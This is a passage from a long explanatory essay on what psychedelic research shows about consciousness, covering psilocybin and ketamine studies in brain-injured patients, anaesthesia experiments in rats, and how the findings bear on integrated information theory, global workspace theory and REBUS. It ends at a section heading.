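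The first ethical objection is that these patients cannot consent. Scott and Carhart-Harris argue that research on them is still legitimate if the risks are in proportion to the likely benefits. They compare psilocybin favourably with electrodes implanted deep in the brain, which doctors have tried for 50 years without consistent success. A harder problem is what they call the self-awareness paradox, in which a patient becomes aware enough to understand how badly injured they are. Scott told DoubleBlind's *Can Psychedelics Jumpstart Consciousness?* that doctors might "wake someone up to the reality that two years have passed". Any effective treatment carries that risk, but the bioethicist Andrew Peterson identified one specific to psychedelics, that a bad trip would give the patient a "nightmarish awakening".

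Scott and Carhart-Harris expect bad experiences to be rare and perhaps milder in people with little awareness. This is a guess, and a patient who cannot speak could not tell them if it was wrong. They planned to start with low doses, have familiar carers present, and watch heart rate and blood pressure for signs of distress.

### One patient given psilocybin

The first published attempt took place at a patient's home in Colorado. Cardone, Núñez and colleagues, in *Psilocybin for disorders of consciousness* (2025), describe a 41-year-old woman who was minimally conscious a year after a traumatic brain injury. Her husband, who was also her main carer, had read about the idea and contacted the researchers. He gave her a tincture containing about 25 milligrams of psilocybin through her feeding tube, with music playing and a doctor present. She had already received smaller doses. The ethics committee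 in Liège, where the researchers work, said it could not give an opinion on something done outside Belgium, but did not object to publication.

Her husband, who had practised the method for months, scored her responses on a scale from 0 to 8.

| Time | Score | What she did |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | 4 | Followed things with her eyes |
| Shortly before the dose | 6 | Also looked up when asked |
| 1 hour after | 1 | Opened her eyes only |
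| 2.5 hours after | 1 | Opened her eyes only |
| 3.25 hours after | 4 | Followed things with her eyes |
| 4.25 hours after | 4 | Followed things with her eyes |

Meanwhile the Lempel-Ziv complexity of her EEG rose from 0.30 to 0.47, slow activity decreased, and fast activity increased. She also lifted both legs and held them up. Before this, she had raised the right one only after the smaller doses of psilocybin. Her blood pressure rose to 158/82, and the team treated it.

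The rise in complexity is large, but it comes from one patient, with no placebo. The tiny p-value comes from comparing 19 electrodes on the same head, so it doesn't show how other patients would respond. Her condition varied within a day even before the dose. Music played only after she had taken the drug, and sound might raise complexity by itself. One of her legs was shivering, so muscle activity may also have contributed. The researchers reply that the recordings after the dose were the cleanest, with 133 usable stretches compared with 88 before it.

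Cardone and colleagues think it very unlikely that psilocybin made her unconscious. They suggest she was having an inner experience while disconnected from her surroundings, as people can be in dreams and under ketamine anaesthesia. But she could not report anything, so the evidence for an inner experience is the complexity itself, which is what the study was meant to test.

The team says that only richer behaviour without a substantial rise in complexity would have falsified its hypothesis. Scott and Carhart-Harris set a stricter test for theirs in 2019, writing that a rise in complexity without more awareness would count against it. In *The entropic brain today* (2026), Carhart-Harris accepts that the case tempers optimism. He suggests that the patient's phenomenal consciousness (having experiences at all) might have expanded without her access consciousness (being able to use those experiences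 to think and act). This could be true, but unless researchers can detect the experiences without relying on complexity, no patient who fails to respond could count against the hypothesis.

She was also already minimally conscious, so her case tests whether psilocybin can improve impaired consciousness. It leaves open whether the drug can restore consciousness in someone who has none.

### Ketamine and simulated patients

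Ketamine has had a better-controlled trial, though it is not a classic psychedelic. In *A pilot human study using ketamine to treat disorders of consciousness*, Cardone, Bonhomme and colleagues (2025) gave three patients ketamine and salt water in separate sessions, without telling the assessors which was which. Lempel-Ziv complexity was higher on ketamine, but a second index, a machine-learning estimate of awareness based on the EEG, did not change. None of the patients improved enough for a better diagnosis, and the two who were minimally conscious became unresponsive during the infusion. One of these two, who could sometimes answer questions, said no when asked whether he had experienced or remembered anything. The third patient, who was in a vegetative state, moved his leg in one of three attempts when asked.

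That answer is the closest any of these patients has come to giving a report, and it does not support the idea of a hidden rich experience. But he may have forgotten such an experience, and his answers were unreliable even at his best.

According to *Pharmacological treatments in disorders of consciousness*, a review from October 2026, these two small studies, with four patients in total, are the only published clinical evidence. A related study, *Esketamine Preserves Network Connectivity and Promotes Recovery in Consciousness Disorders*, compared esketamine, a form of ketamine, with propofol, another anaesthetic, in such patients. Three months later, the esketamine group had improved more. The study had no group that received neither drug, so the difference could mean that esketamine helps or that propofol slows recovery.

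*A Virtual Clinical Trial of Psychedelics* simulated LSD and psilocybin in computer models of individual patients' brains, built from their scans. The drugs moved the simulated activity closer to a boundary between order and disorder, more so in models of minimally conscious patients than of vegetative ones. Such a simulation can suggest which patients to study first, but it cannot show whether a patient given the drug would have an experience.

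### Anaesthesia, sedation and sleep

The clearest result in unconscious brains comes from rats. *Psychedelic-mediated Reversal of General Anesthesia and Restoration of Brain Dynamics in Rat* (Huels, Kolbman and colleagues, 2025) reports that rats woke up when injected with the psychedelic DOI, even though they were still receiving the anesthetic propofol or isoflurane. Brain activity at 125 to 165 cycles per second also became coordinated across the cortex again. A serotonin 2A blocker prevented both changes, and lisuride, a non-psychedelic drug that acts on the same receptor, did not wake the rats. Scott and Carhart-Harris cite a similar report from the 1950s that LSD counteracted barbiturates in cats.

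Drugs that aren't psychedelics can also promote waking from anaesthesia, so the comparison with lisuride doesn't establish that whatever makes a drug psychedelic also restores consciousness. The International Anesthesia Research Society reports work by Kathleen Vincent in which methylphenidate sped up waking from the same two anaesthetics. *Dopaminergic System in Promoting Recovery from General Anesthesia* reports that amphetamine also woke animals from propofol. DOI may therefore wake rats by increasing arousal, with consciousness returning as a consequence.

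Brain recordings can also be a poor guide to how soon an animal will wake, or whether it is awake. In *Paradoxical Emergence*, rats received a small dose of ketamine during isoflurane anaesthesia. Their EEG then looked more deeply anaesthetised, with near-silent stretches taking up 84% of the recording instead of 37%. Yet after the isoflurane stopped, they woke in 494 seconds on average, compared with 877 without ketamine. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists discover psychedelic drug 5-MeO-DMT induces a state of “paradoxical wake”*, describes awake, moving animals with brain waves typical of deep sleep. 5-MeO-DMT, a relative of DMT, binds more strongly to the serotonin 1A receptor than to 2A.

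In the closest experiment in people, Sutherland, Nicholas and colleagues gave volunteers 25 milligrams of psilocybin together with midazolam, a sedative that stops people forming memories. *Electrophysiological effects of psilocybin co-administered with midazolam* reports that Lempel-Ziv complexity still rose over the following hours, and that the changes were related to the volunteers' ratings of the experience. Carhart-Harris counts this as indirect support for treating patients. But the researchers chose doses that kept the volunteers conscious, so the study shows only that psilocybin still works when people are drowsy.

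Little research has examined psychedelics and sleep. *Psychedelic-Induced Neural Plasticity* reports that people who take psilocybin during the day take longer to reach dreaming sleep that night and have weaker slow waves in their first sleep cycle, but by then most of the drug has gone. Rodent experiments come closer to testing the drug on a sleeping brain. Psilocybin keeps the animals awake for longer, and once they reach deep sleep, their fast cortical activity is more coordinated than usual. A psychedelic can evidently alter a sleeping brain without waking it, but we can't tell from the recordings whether the animal experiences anything more as a result.

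### What the possible results would mean

Scott and Carhart-Harris suggested testing psilocybin in healthy volunteers under sedation or in dreamless sleep. These volunteers have intact brains, and researchers can wake them and ask what they experienced.

If complexity rose and awareness returned, that would support a link between the two, but it would not show that complexity restored awareness, because complexity is higher in waking than in anaesthesia whatever wakes the person. The researchers would need to compare psilocybin with a stimulant that raises arousal equally, and check whether complexity rose before the first signs of awareness. If awareness returned while complexity stayed low, complexity could not be necessary for it.

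If complexity rose to its waking level and volunteers reported no experience when woken, varied spontaneous activity would not be sufficient for consciousness. If PCI, measured at the same time, stayed low, as it does in people who remember nothing after propofol, it would be the better candidate for tracking the state NCC. If neither complexity nor awareness changed in healthy volunteers, the dose might have been too small. In patients, the injury might have destroyed the cells the drug acts on, and long-term use of some antidepressants can reduce the number of serotonin 2A receptors.

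All of these tests depend on memory. A volunteer who had a vivid experience under midazolam might honestly say afterwards that nothing had happened. Memory is less of a problem in sleep studies, because researchers can wake the same person repeatedly and ask at once what they experienced. But it is difficult to give enough psilocybin to change the brain without waking the sleeper.

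## What the evidence means for theories that tie experience to integration

The evidence from psychedelics fits both integrated information theory (IIT) and global neuronal workspace theory, so it does little to decide between them. According to IIT, consciousness is identical to a system's integrated cause-effect power, roughly how much its parts influence one another as a whole. According to workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many processes. Both theories treat some kind of integration as a condition of experience, so drugs that loosen the brain's networks look like a natural test of them.

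However, researchers use the word "integration" in several ways, and have described the same drugs in opposite terms. Imperial College London's 2017 press release on the signal-diversity findings quoted Seth as saying that the brain's electrical activity on psychedelics was less "integrated" than usual. The introduction to *Lysergic acid diethylamide-derived excitatory/inhibitory ratio change enhances global synchrony* lists weaker individual networks and greater integration across the whole brain among LSD's known effects.

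### What phi measures

Giulio Tononi built IIT on the idea that experience is both differentiated and integrated. It is differentiated because any experience is one of a vast number that the person could have had. It is integrated because it comes as a whole, so someone looking at a red ball does not have separate experiences of red and roundness. A camera sensor with a million pixels is highly differentiated because it can be in an enormous number of states. But no pixel affects any other, so sawing the sensor in half would not change what either half does. By IIT's standard, the sensor has no experience of the picture.

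*Restructuring consciousness* (Gallimore, 2015) applies the theory to psychedelics and explains how it measures integration. Any group of interacting elements, such as columns of neurons in the cortex, is a "mechanism". A mechanism's present state makes some past and future states of the system more likely than others. The further these probabilities are from what they would be if nothing were known about the system, the more cause-effect information the mechanism has. To find out how much of this information is integrated, a researcher would cut the mechanism in two in every possible way and see how much information each cut destroys. The loss from the least damaging cut is the mechanism's integrated information, written as a small phi (φ).

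In IIT, a mechanism with a φ above zero adds a "concept" to the experience. The past and future states the mechanism makes likely determine what the concept is about, and φ determines how strongly it is present. A similar calculation for the whole system gives capital phi (Φ), which is what people usually mean by "phi". According to the theory, the set of elements with the most Φ is conscious, Φ measures how conscious it is, and the arrangement of its concepts is what the experience is like.

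Two pairs of switches show why nobody can work out phi from correlations. In the first pair, each switch copies the position the other had a moment ago, with a rare random error. Over a long run, the two are in the same position about half the time, so the correlation between them is zero. But each almost completely controls the other, so the pair is integrated in IIT's sense. In the second pair, both switches copy a third switch. Their positions match perfectly, but the pair is not integrated, because moving one switch has no effect on the other.

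Gallimore points out that something similar happens in real brains under the anaesthetic propofol, when alpha rhythms in different places become unusually synchronized while the regions influence one another much less. He adds that, in IIT, a silent neuron can be as informative as a firing one. The fall in blood flow that the first Imperial College study found after psilocybin would therefore not imply less consciousness, even if it reflected less neural activity.

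Phi is also impossible to calculate for a brain. Every combination of elements is a possible mechanism, so a brain divided into only 232 regions has about 7 × 10<sup>69</sup> possible mechanisms. The calculation also requires knowing what would follow from every possible state, including states that the brain never enters during a recording. Researchers therefore have to use substitute measures, which may disagree with one another.

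### Why looser networks do not settle whether integration fell

Suppose a toy brain has two networks of two regions each. When the person is sober, regions in the same network correlate at 0.6 and regions in different networks correlate at 0. On the drug, the correlation within networks falls to 0.4 and the correlation between networks rises to 0.2. Many scanning studies have described this kind of "loosening".

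If the signals are Gaussian (their values follow bell curves), two signals with correlation *r* share this much information, in bits:

*I* = −½ log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *r*<sup>2</sup>)

When the person is sober, the two regions in each network share 0.32 bits, for a total of 0.64. On the drug, each pair shares only 0.126 bits, for a total of 0.25, but the two networks now also share information with each other. Because all four correlations between the networks are equal, the average of a network's two regions contains all the information its signals carry about the other network. Averaging cancels some of the activity unique to each region, so the two averages have a correlation of 0.2/0.7, or 0.286, and share about 0.06 bits.

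| | Sober | On the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Information shared inside the two networks | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Information shared between the two networks | 0 | 0.06 |
| Total shared information | 0.64 | 0.31 |

The brain became less integrated as measured by the total, which fell by half, but more integrated as measured by the information shared between the networks, which rose from zero. The second measure is closer to how IIT measures integration, which is by what the least damaging cut would destroy. In the sober brain, a cut between the networks destroys nothing. On the drug, that cut is still the least damaging, but it destroys 0.06 bits.

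Whether the total rises or falls depends on how much the correlation within networks falls, if it falls at all. If that correlation stayed at 0.6 while the correlation between networks rose to 0.2, the total would rise from 0.64 to 0.69. The mega-analysis by Girn and colleagues found good evidence that coupling between some networks increases, but much weaker evidence that connectivity within them falls.

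Neither number is phi, because both are calculated from correlations, which would be the same whether the regions were influencing one another or were all driven by breathing, blood vessels or a distant brain area.

### Gallimore's account of the psychedelic state

Gallimore starts from the finding that the brain moves through a wider range of states after psilocybin, and in a less predictable order. In IIT, a wider range of states does not by itself mean more information. Adding random noise to a system would make it enter more states, but its present state would not help predict which random state comes next. Gallimore therefore suggests that under psychedelics, each mechanism's present state constrains the past and future less.

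To model this, Gallimore mixes a mechanism's ordinary probabilities, *R*, with the probabilities *U* that would apply if nothing constrained the system:

*R*′ = (1 − *t*)*R* + *tU*

Here *t* is the share of *U* in the mixture, from 0 to 1. IIT measures a mechanism's information as the distance between its probabilities and *U*, which is how much probability you would have to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. Gallimore proves that the distance for *R*′ is at most (1 − *t*) times the distance for *R*, so the mixture never has more information than *R*.

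Suppose a system has four possible next states, all equally far apart, and a mechanism that guarantees the first. If the drug mixes in 40% of *U*, the numbers are as follows.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Distance from *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober (*R*) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| On the drug (*R*′) | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| No constraint (*U*) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

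Three states that were impossible now have some probability, so Gallimore says the concept is "about more things". He thinks this is why the experience feels richer. The mechanism also gives less information about what comes next, which he links to people's difficulty concentrating and following a train of thought.

Concepts with more states also overlap more. The concepts of an apple and an orange already share some features. On a psychedelic, concepts that are normally separate might share some too. Gallimore gives the example of Albert Hofmann, the chemist who discovered LSD's effects and, while on the drug, saw his neighbour as a malevolent witch in a coloured mask. In the same way, ego dissolution might come from an overlap between the concepts of self and other.

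None of this gives a firm prediction for phi. Each mechanism's φ depends on how much information it has and how integrated that information is. In Gallimore's model, psychedelics lower the information, but when he wrote, the evidence on integration was mixed. MEG had shown less synchronized activity after psilocybin, while scans had shown stronger coupling between networks. If integration increased, some mechanisms could gain φ despite having less information, and some that had contributed nothing to experience might begin to contribute. The brain could then have more but weaker concepts, and phi could go up or down. Gallimore tentatively predicts that classic psychedelics preserve integration, and with it phi. He suspects that high doses of ketamine do not, which would explain why ketamine is also an anaesthetic.

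Gallimore's model starts with its weakest step, which takes the imaging results as given and infers from them that mechanisms constrain the brain less. But a system can enter more states without being less constrained. A clock with twelve positions has more states than one with two, yet each position determines the next just as strictly. The brain on psilocybin might likewise pass through more states because its regions interact in more ways. The model is also compatible with a rise, a fall or no change in phi, so measuring phi alone could not refute it.

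### Testing the account with magnetic pulses

Gallimore proposed measuring the perturbational complexity index (PCI) in people on psychedelics, because the brain's response to a magnetic pulse shows how its regions affect one another. Eight years later, Ort and colleagues measured PCI in people on psilocybin and found no reliable change.

An unchanged PCI agrees with Gallimore's prediction that psilocybin preserves integration. It does not show the loss of information he expected, but the method may not be well suited to detecting that loss, because averaging over many pulses removes the random variation that his model implies would increase. Still, if the drug made 40% of every response random, the average response should shrink by roughly 40%. Ort and colleagues found no reliable change in the overall strength of the average response, so a loss that large seems unlikely.

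Gallimore's explanation of ketamine has less support. People who were unresponsive under ketamine anaesthesia later reported dreams, and their PCI had stayed in the waking range. This counts against his explanation but fits IIT itself, since both the experience and the complex brain response were still there.

IIT also fits well with the finding that signal diversity rises on psilocybin while PCI does not. On Gallimore's reading of the theory, added randomness should raise diversity without adding any information. Schartner and colleagues had presented their diversity results as support for integrated information and complexity theories, but diversity is only half of what IIT requires, and a camera sensor recording static would score highly on it.

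Low PCI during a vivid psychedelic experience would have been a serious problem for IIT, so the theory has passed a real test. But workspace theorists would expect the same result, because a brain that can broadcast content widely should also spread the effects of a magnetic pulse. The test also reveals little about what the experience is like, which in IIT depends on the arrangement of concepts, not the amount of phi.

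### Estimates of integration under LSD

Researchers have also tried to estimate integration from scans. Luppi, Carhart-Harris and colleagues (2021), in *LSD alters dynamic integration and segregation in the human brain*, reanalysed two resting scans from the 15 volunteers in the Imperial College LSD study. They divided the brain into 232 regions and calculated the correlations between them in overlapping 44-second windows. In each window they sorted the regions into modules, groups of regions whose activity rises and falls together. An algorithm then divided the windows into mainly integrated ones, where more of the regions' connections ran between modules, and mainly segregated ones, where more stayed within them.

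On placebo, the volunteers' brains were in the integrated state about 69% of the time, and LSD did not reliably change this. Nor did it make the switching between the two states less predictable. Other measures from the same scans did change:

| Measure over the whole scan | Change on LSD | What it suggests about integration |
|---|---|---|
| Share of negative correlations between regions | Lower | Networks are less separate |
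| Number of steps needed to get from one region to another, relative to random and regular networks | Higher | The brain is less integrated |
| Clustering of connections into tight local groups | Higher | Local groups are more specialised |

Depending on the measure, LSD increased integration, decreased it or left it unchanged, so the problem with the toy brain also occurs in real data.

Luppi and colleagues conclude that LSD acts mainly on the segregated state. They found reliable changes in the connections between particular regions only in segregated windows. Their evidence for a difference between the states is weak on the broader measures. A measure of how varied the correlations are rose by 0.042 in segregated windows and 0.037 in integrated ones, but only the segregated increase was statistically reliable. The share of negative correlations fell by 4.4 percentage points in segregated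 windows and 5.7 in integrated ones, and again only the segregated change was reliable. With 15 people, two changes of similar size can easily differ in whether they are statistically reliable.

The researchers had expected LSD's effects to be roughly the opposite of those of anaesthesia and severe brain injury, but the results were less clear-cut. In unconscious people, complexity falls mainly in the integrated state, whereas most of the reliable changes on LSD were in the segregated state. Negative correlations become rarer both in unconscious people and on LSD, which is hard to reconcile with placing unconsciousness and the LSD state at opposite ends of a single scale.

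Reported ego dissolution was greater in people whose networks moved further towards a "small-world" structure, which combines tight local clusters with short routes across the brain. Luppi and colleagues searched for such correlations without correcting for the number they tested, though they kept only those that held under three ways of dividing the brain. They write their small-world measure as φ, but it is unrelated to the φ of IIT.

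All these estimates come from correlations. *Effective connectivity changes in LSD-induced altered states of consciousness in humans* comes closer to what IIT requires because it modelled directed influence. Under LSD, the thalamus gained influence over one cortical region and lost influence over another. The model covered only four regions and the changes were mixed, so it gives no estimate of phi either.

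The psychedelic data therefore do not count as evidence for or against IIT. The best reason to doubt the theory is that fairly simple arrangements of logic gates, which hardly anyone would think conscious, can have a large phi, as Yaden and colleagues point out. Studying psilocybin's effects on the human brain could not resolve this objection.

### What workspace theory predicts

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the global workspace, and Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and their colleagues developed it into a theory about neurons. In their theory, the brain runs many specialised processes at once without consciousness, such as recognising a face or working out the grammar of a sentence. The results compete for a workspace with limited room, which depends on neurons with long connections, many of them in the prefrontal and parietal cortex. A result that wins becomes available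 to memory, speech, planning and deliberate action all at once, and this availability makes it conscious.

People on psilocybin see more vivid colours and elaborate images, yet they respond more slowly and track fewer moving dots. This conflicts with the simplest reading of workspace theory, which predicts that someone with a more vivid experience should have more information to use. A workspace theorist could explain the conflict in several ways.

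One explanation is that imagery fills much of the workspace and leaves less room for the dots. If so, people should track the dots normally when the imagery is gone. But volunteers who took ketanserin before the psychedelic had few of the visual effects and still tracked the dots poorly. This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, although there were only eight volunteers and something other than imagery, such as a wandering mind, might have taken up the room.

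Another explanation is that the broadcast works but the drug impairs the processes that receive it. A person may be fully conscious of the dots and still lose track of them because their attention or memory is impaired. This is plausible, since the drug acts on receptors throughout the brain. But if theorists can attribute every failure to the receiving processes, they cannot use performance to test whether the broadcast took place.

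Vividness may also have little to do with broadcasting. Eric Schwitzgebel's *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?* describes Dehaene's version of workspace theory, in which entry is all-or-nothing. A process either "ignites" and reaches everything available or stays unconscious. On this version, a patch of red that enters the workspace is as fully present in a sober person as in one on LSD, and any extra vividness has to come from what the sensory areas send.

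The philosopher Daniel Dennett compares consciousness to fame, which comes in degrees. In his view, a content is more conscious the more it influences the rest of the brain. Psychedelic imagery is famous in this sense, because it holds people's attention and they can describe it in detail afterwards. The dots have lost influence but the visions have not, so the data are compatible with Dennett's version too.

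The scans add little evidence, because ignition takes a fraction of a second and the scanner's signal lags by several seconds. In the mega-analysis, two of the three frontoparietal subnetworks became more coupled to visual networks, which a supporter might read as more broadcasting, but a slow correlation at rest cannot show that any particular image reached the workspace.

A better test would be to show volunteers barely visible pictures, on psilocybin and on placebo, and ask after each one whether they saw it. Workspace theorists expect a late, widespread electrical response to seen pictures and a much weaker one to unseen pictures. If people on the drug clearly saw pictures without producing that response, that would be strong evidence against the theory. So far, the psychedelic data count only against the idea that being more conscious always means being better at using what one is conscious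 of. They do not discriminate between workspace theory and IIT, and the two may not be wholly opposed. Luppi combines the workspace with integrated information in *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition*.

### Whether one number can describe a conscious state

Farrow reports a harsher view from Bayne, who considers the psychedelic evidence bad news for both theories because they rely on a one-dimensional idea of consciousness. When asked in the interview published as Carter and Preller how their argument conflicts with other theories, Carter named no theories and said only that consciousness is not a single thing that goes up or down.

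Bayne defended the criticism of IIT in *How to study consciousness as a natural phenomenon* (Bayne, Bucci and Koroma, 2019). The interviewers objected that IIT ranks states by integrated information, so evidence about attention and memory might be irrelevant. They added that Gallimore's analysis does not clearly rank the psychedelic state higher either. Bayne replied that IIT's supporters may define "level" as the amount of integrated information, but that only someone who already accepted the theory would have a reason to do so. He argued that they are wrong if they mean what researchers have usually meant by "level", because a rise in that sense brings a general improvement in thinking and behaviour.

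The reply's point about the word is fair, but it does not show that phi is the wrong quantity. Dreamers cannot respond to the world and often reason badly, but researchers count them as conscious and find a high PCI in dreaming sleep. Researchers therefore already use a notion of consciousness that does not depend on general ability.

IIT is also less one-dimensional than the objection suggests. Phi is a single number, but two states with the same phi can differ in many ways in how their concepts are arranged. Fortier-Davy and Millière argue that ranking states requires some way of weighing gains on one dimension against losses on another. IIT has one, because each concept adds to the total according to its φ, though these weights may not be right. The objection applies even less to workspace theory, whose central claim is about which contents are conscious and does not require ranking whole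 states.

Bayne's other objection is to the "axioms" from which Tononi and others derive IIT, which are supposed to be self-evident truths about every experience. Bayne doubts that any such truths exist. He also thinks ego dissolution shows that experience does not require a sense of being a single subject, although many people would have found this requirement obvious. Ego dissolution does not directly contradict IIT, because a system can have its own perspective without any concept of itself. But it does show that introspection is an unsafe way to decide what every experience must include. That is a reason to be cautious about the axioms, but it is not evidence against phi.

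### Relaxed beliefs as an account of content

REBUS (relaxed beliefs under psychedelics), a model from Carhart-Harris and the neuroscientist Karl Friston, concerns what a psychedelic experience is like, and says little about why there is any experience. It joins the entropic brain hypothesis to the idea that the brain constantly predicts its own input. On this view, what people perceive is a compromise between an expectation and the evidence of the senses, in which each counts according to how reliable the brain takes it to be:

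perceived value = (*w*<sub>E</sub> × expected value + *w*<sub>S</sub> × sensed value) / (*w*<sub>E</sub> + *w*<sub>S</sub>)

Suppose a person looks at a wall. They expect its speed to be 0, but small eye movements produce a signal that suggests a speed of 1. If the expectation has a weight of 9 and the signal a weight of 1, the perceived speed is the weighted average, 0.1, which may be too slow to notice. If a drug lowers the expectation's weight to 1, the perceived speed rises to 0.5 and the wall seems to move. REBUS applies the same reasoning to high-level beliefs, including beliefs about oneself, and places many of them in the default mode network.

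A ship's navigation computer combines its predicted position with a satellite reading in much the same way, but few people would call it conscious for that reason. The calculation shows how the content of an experience might change, assuming there is an experience. Some supporters of the free energy principle, the broader theory behind this part of REBUS, claim that it can explain how and why it feels like something to be a living system. Yaden and colleagues see little to no hope that REBUS can explain this. They think IIT and workspace theory have the same limit, because measuring phi or dissecting the workspace would not explain why physical processes feel like anything.

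The evidence for REBUS as a theory of content is mixed. Psychedelics weaken the alpha rhythm, which Melani and colleagues link to prediction. But if the drugs loosened expectations, people's brains should show more surprise at unexpected events, and Yaden and colleagues report that studies disagree on whether they do. They also cite a finding that LSD increased the flow of information from the parahippocampal gyrus to the visual cortex, whereas REBUS would lead us to expect less influence from a higher area on a lower one. The drugs' effects are also not specific to the default mode network, since most studies that find changes there find changes at least as large in networks for outward attention.

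DMT poses another difficulty for REBUS. People who take it often see whole worlds with their eyes closed, when their senses supply very little. Melani and colleagues describe this as a switch from processing outside information to processing driven from within, as in dreaming. A supporter of REBUS could reply that weaker high-level beliefs also release activity from memory and other intermediate stages, but this makes the model more flexible and harder to test. Whether or not REBUS is right, it is compatible with both IIT and workspace theory because it concerns a different question.

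### The Cogitate test

The most ambitious direct test of IIT against workspace theory used no drugs. For *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025), supporters of both theories agreed in advance with neutral researchers on what each theory predicted. The Cogitate Consortium then showed 256 people clearly visible faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and recorded their brain activity with functional MRI, MEG or electrodes inside the skull.

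IIT's supporters predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay active and synchronized for as long as a picture was visible. Workspace theorists predicted a brief burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when the picture appeared and another when it vanished. The results challenged both theories. Activity at the back lasted as long as the picture, but the predicted synchrony did not. The prefrontal cortex carried some information about what people saw, but not every aspect of it, and the predicted burst when the picture vanished was largely missing.

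Pictures suit such a test because the experimenter controls what people see and when they stop seeing it, whereas nobody can time the start of a vision behind closed eyes to a tenth of a second. But the experience and the picture start and stop together, so activity that follows one also follows the other. A psychedelic could help to separate them if volunteers sometimes went on seeing a picture after it had left the screen. IIT's supporters would then have to predict that activity at the back of the cortex lasts as long as the experience, and workspace theorists would have to predict that the final burst comes when the experience ends.

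## What a drug experiment can and cannot show about neural correlates

A comparison between a psychedelic and a placebo cannot isolate what makes a brain conscious, because the volunteers are conscious on both. The philosopher John Searle raised this objection against experiments on single perceptions, such as the switch from one set of stripes to another in binocular rivalry. He argued that people in these experiments are already conscious, so the results can show how the brain modifies experience but not how it produces experience in the first place. LSD changes far more of a person's experience than such a switch does, but the objection still applies.

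Hohwy (2009), in *The neural correlates of consciousness*, develops the objection with an example about mice. A researcher wants to know whether a substance causes one type of cancer, but every mouse in the study already has another type. If the exposed mice develop the new cancer, the substance may have caused it only because the old one was there. Similarly, a change that psilocybin causes in the visual cortex might produce imagery only because the brain was already conscious. Hohwy thinks such experiments can reveal how the brain selects contents for consciousness, but not what makes the selected contents conscious. He compares this to a school's admission criteria, which tell you little about what it is like to study there.

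Comparing brain scans of conscious and unconscious people picks up differences other than consciousness. A patient who recovers from a vegetative state, for example, regains the ability to plan and respond as well as experience. Researchers could look for unconscious people who process as much information as conscious people do, but the closer the match, the less reason there is to think that those people are unconscious. When Adrian Owen and colleagues asked a patient in a vegetative state to imagine playing tennis, her brain activity resembled that of healthy volunteers, and they concluded that she was conscious. Hohwy therefore doubts that either comparison can find the NCC without the other.

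### What differs and what stays the same

Researchers can still draw two inferences from a psychedelic experiment. A brain feature that differs between ordinary waking and the psychedelic state may help to shape the content of experience, and weaker separation between brain networks is one candidate. A feature that stays the same in waking, dreaming and the psychedelic state may be part of the state NCC, which is what makes a brain conscious at all, and whatever keeps PCI high is a candidate for that.

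A difference between scans taken on and off a drug may be a prerequisite or a consequence of the experience, or a side effect of the drug, rather than the experience's neural correlate. Paßler (2023) also explains in *The exclusionary approach to consciousness* that subtracting one scan from another assumes "pure insertion", meaning that a mental process can be added to the brain while everything else carries on as before. This assumption is unlikely to hold on psilocybin, because vivid imagery draws a person's attention, and the change in attention alters how the brain processes everything else.

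Inferring the neural correlates of consciousness from what stays the same under a drug requires a comparison with unconscious people, since the heart beats and neurons use oxygen in dreamless sleep too. That comparison still doesn't rule out the brainstem's arousal systems, which *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity* classes as a background condition, like the brain's blood supply. A better comparison holds arousal nearly constant. For example, researchers can wake people from a single stage of sleep and compare the times they were dreaming with the times they were not. *Studying the contents and states of consciousness* adds the same comparison under anaesthesia.

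A brain measure can also have the same value in two states for different reasons. Since an NCC need not be necessary for consciousness, the brain might produce waking experience in one way and dreams in another. A researcher who kept only the brain activity that all conscious states share would then discard part of each state's correlate.

Psychedelics may be more useful for ruling out candidate correlates. Paßler proposes a method for doing this because the usual search has produced too many candidates. Among studies of visual contents from 2001 to 2019, 137 experiments placed correlates towards the back of the cortex, 85 in parietal cortex and 71 in the frontal lobes. In this method, researchers keep a person's experience stable while they vary the task, the person's attention or the need to report, and rule out any brain activity that varies. People can reliably tell whether two vivid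 experiences are the same, so the method does not need faint stimuli that they may or may not have seen.

A psychedelic experiment cannot follow this method exactly, because the drug changes the experience. But the volunteers stay conscious throughout, so if a brain feature breaks down on the drug, the brain can be conscious without that feature in its ordinary form. For example, psilocybin weakens the separation between networks, so consciousness does not require the ordinary degree of separation. Psilocybin does not abolish the separation, though, so some minimum may still be necessary.

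### One drug, many changes

A psychedelic changes perception, mood, attention, the sense of time and arousal all at once. It also acts outside the brain, for example on serotonin 2A receptors in the gut. Suppose that the alpha rhythm weakens on the drug while imagery, anxiety and heart rate all increase. The weaker rhythm might be related to any of these changes or to none. Scanning more people would not show which if they all had every change. The researchers would need a condition in which imagery increases but anxiety does not, and a similar condition for every other feature they wanted to separate.

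The brain measures can be just as unclear. According to Yaden and colleagues, researchers have inferred greater "entropy" from weaker synchrony in electrical recordings, from the variance of the functional MRI signal, and from changes in connectivity over time. These measures may pick up different sources of signal and noise, so studies that all report greater entropy may have found different changes.

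Researchers who compare many brain measures with many ratings will also find relationships by chance. Suppose a team divides the cortex into 17 subnetworks, as Girn and colleagues did, and measures the coupling of all 17 × 16 / 2 = 136 pairs. If it then correlates the change in each pair with each of the eleven subscales of the Altered States of Consciousness scale, it runs 136 × 11 = 1,496 tests. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the team should expect about 75 "significant" correlations even if none of these connections has anything to do with experience.

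These 75 results would probably look like a meaningful pattern, because false results would come in clusters. Pairs that share a network tend to change together, and people who rate one subscale highly tend to rate others highly too.

Small samples make the problem worse. With 20 people, a correlation must exceed about 0.44 in either direction to be significant at the 0.05 level. If the true correlation is 0.3, only about one study in four would detect it, and every study that did would overestimate it. The simplest correction for multiple tests is to divide the significance threshold by 1,496, which raises the required correlation to about 0.79. The team would then avoid nearly all false positives but miss most true correlations.

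Chance may partly explain why researchers have linked ego dissolution to so many different brain changes. *What fMRI studies say about the nature of the psychedelic effect* lists at least six, including weaker communication between the two halves of the brain and stronger global connectivity.

### Other drugs, doses and better reports

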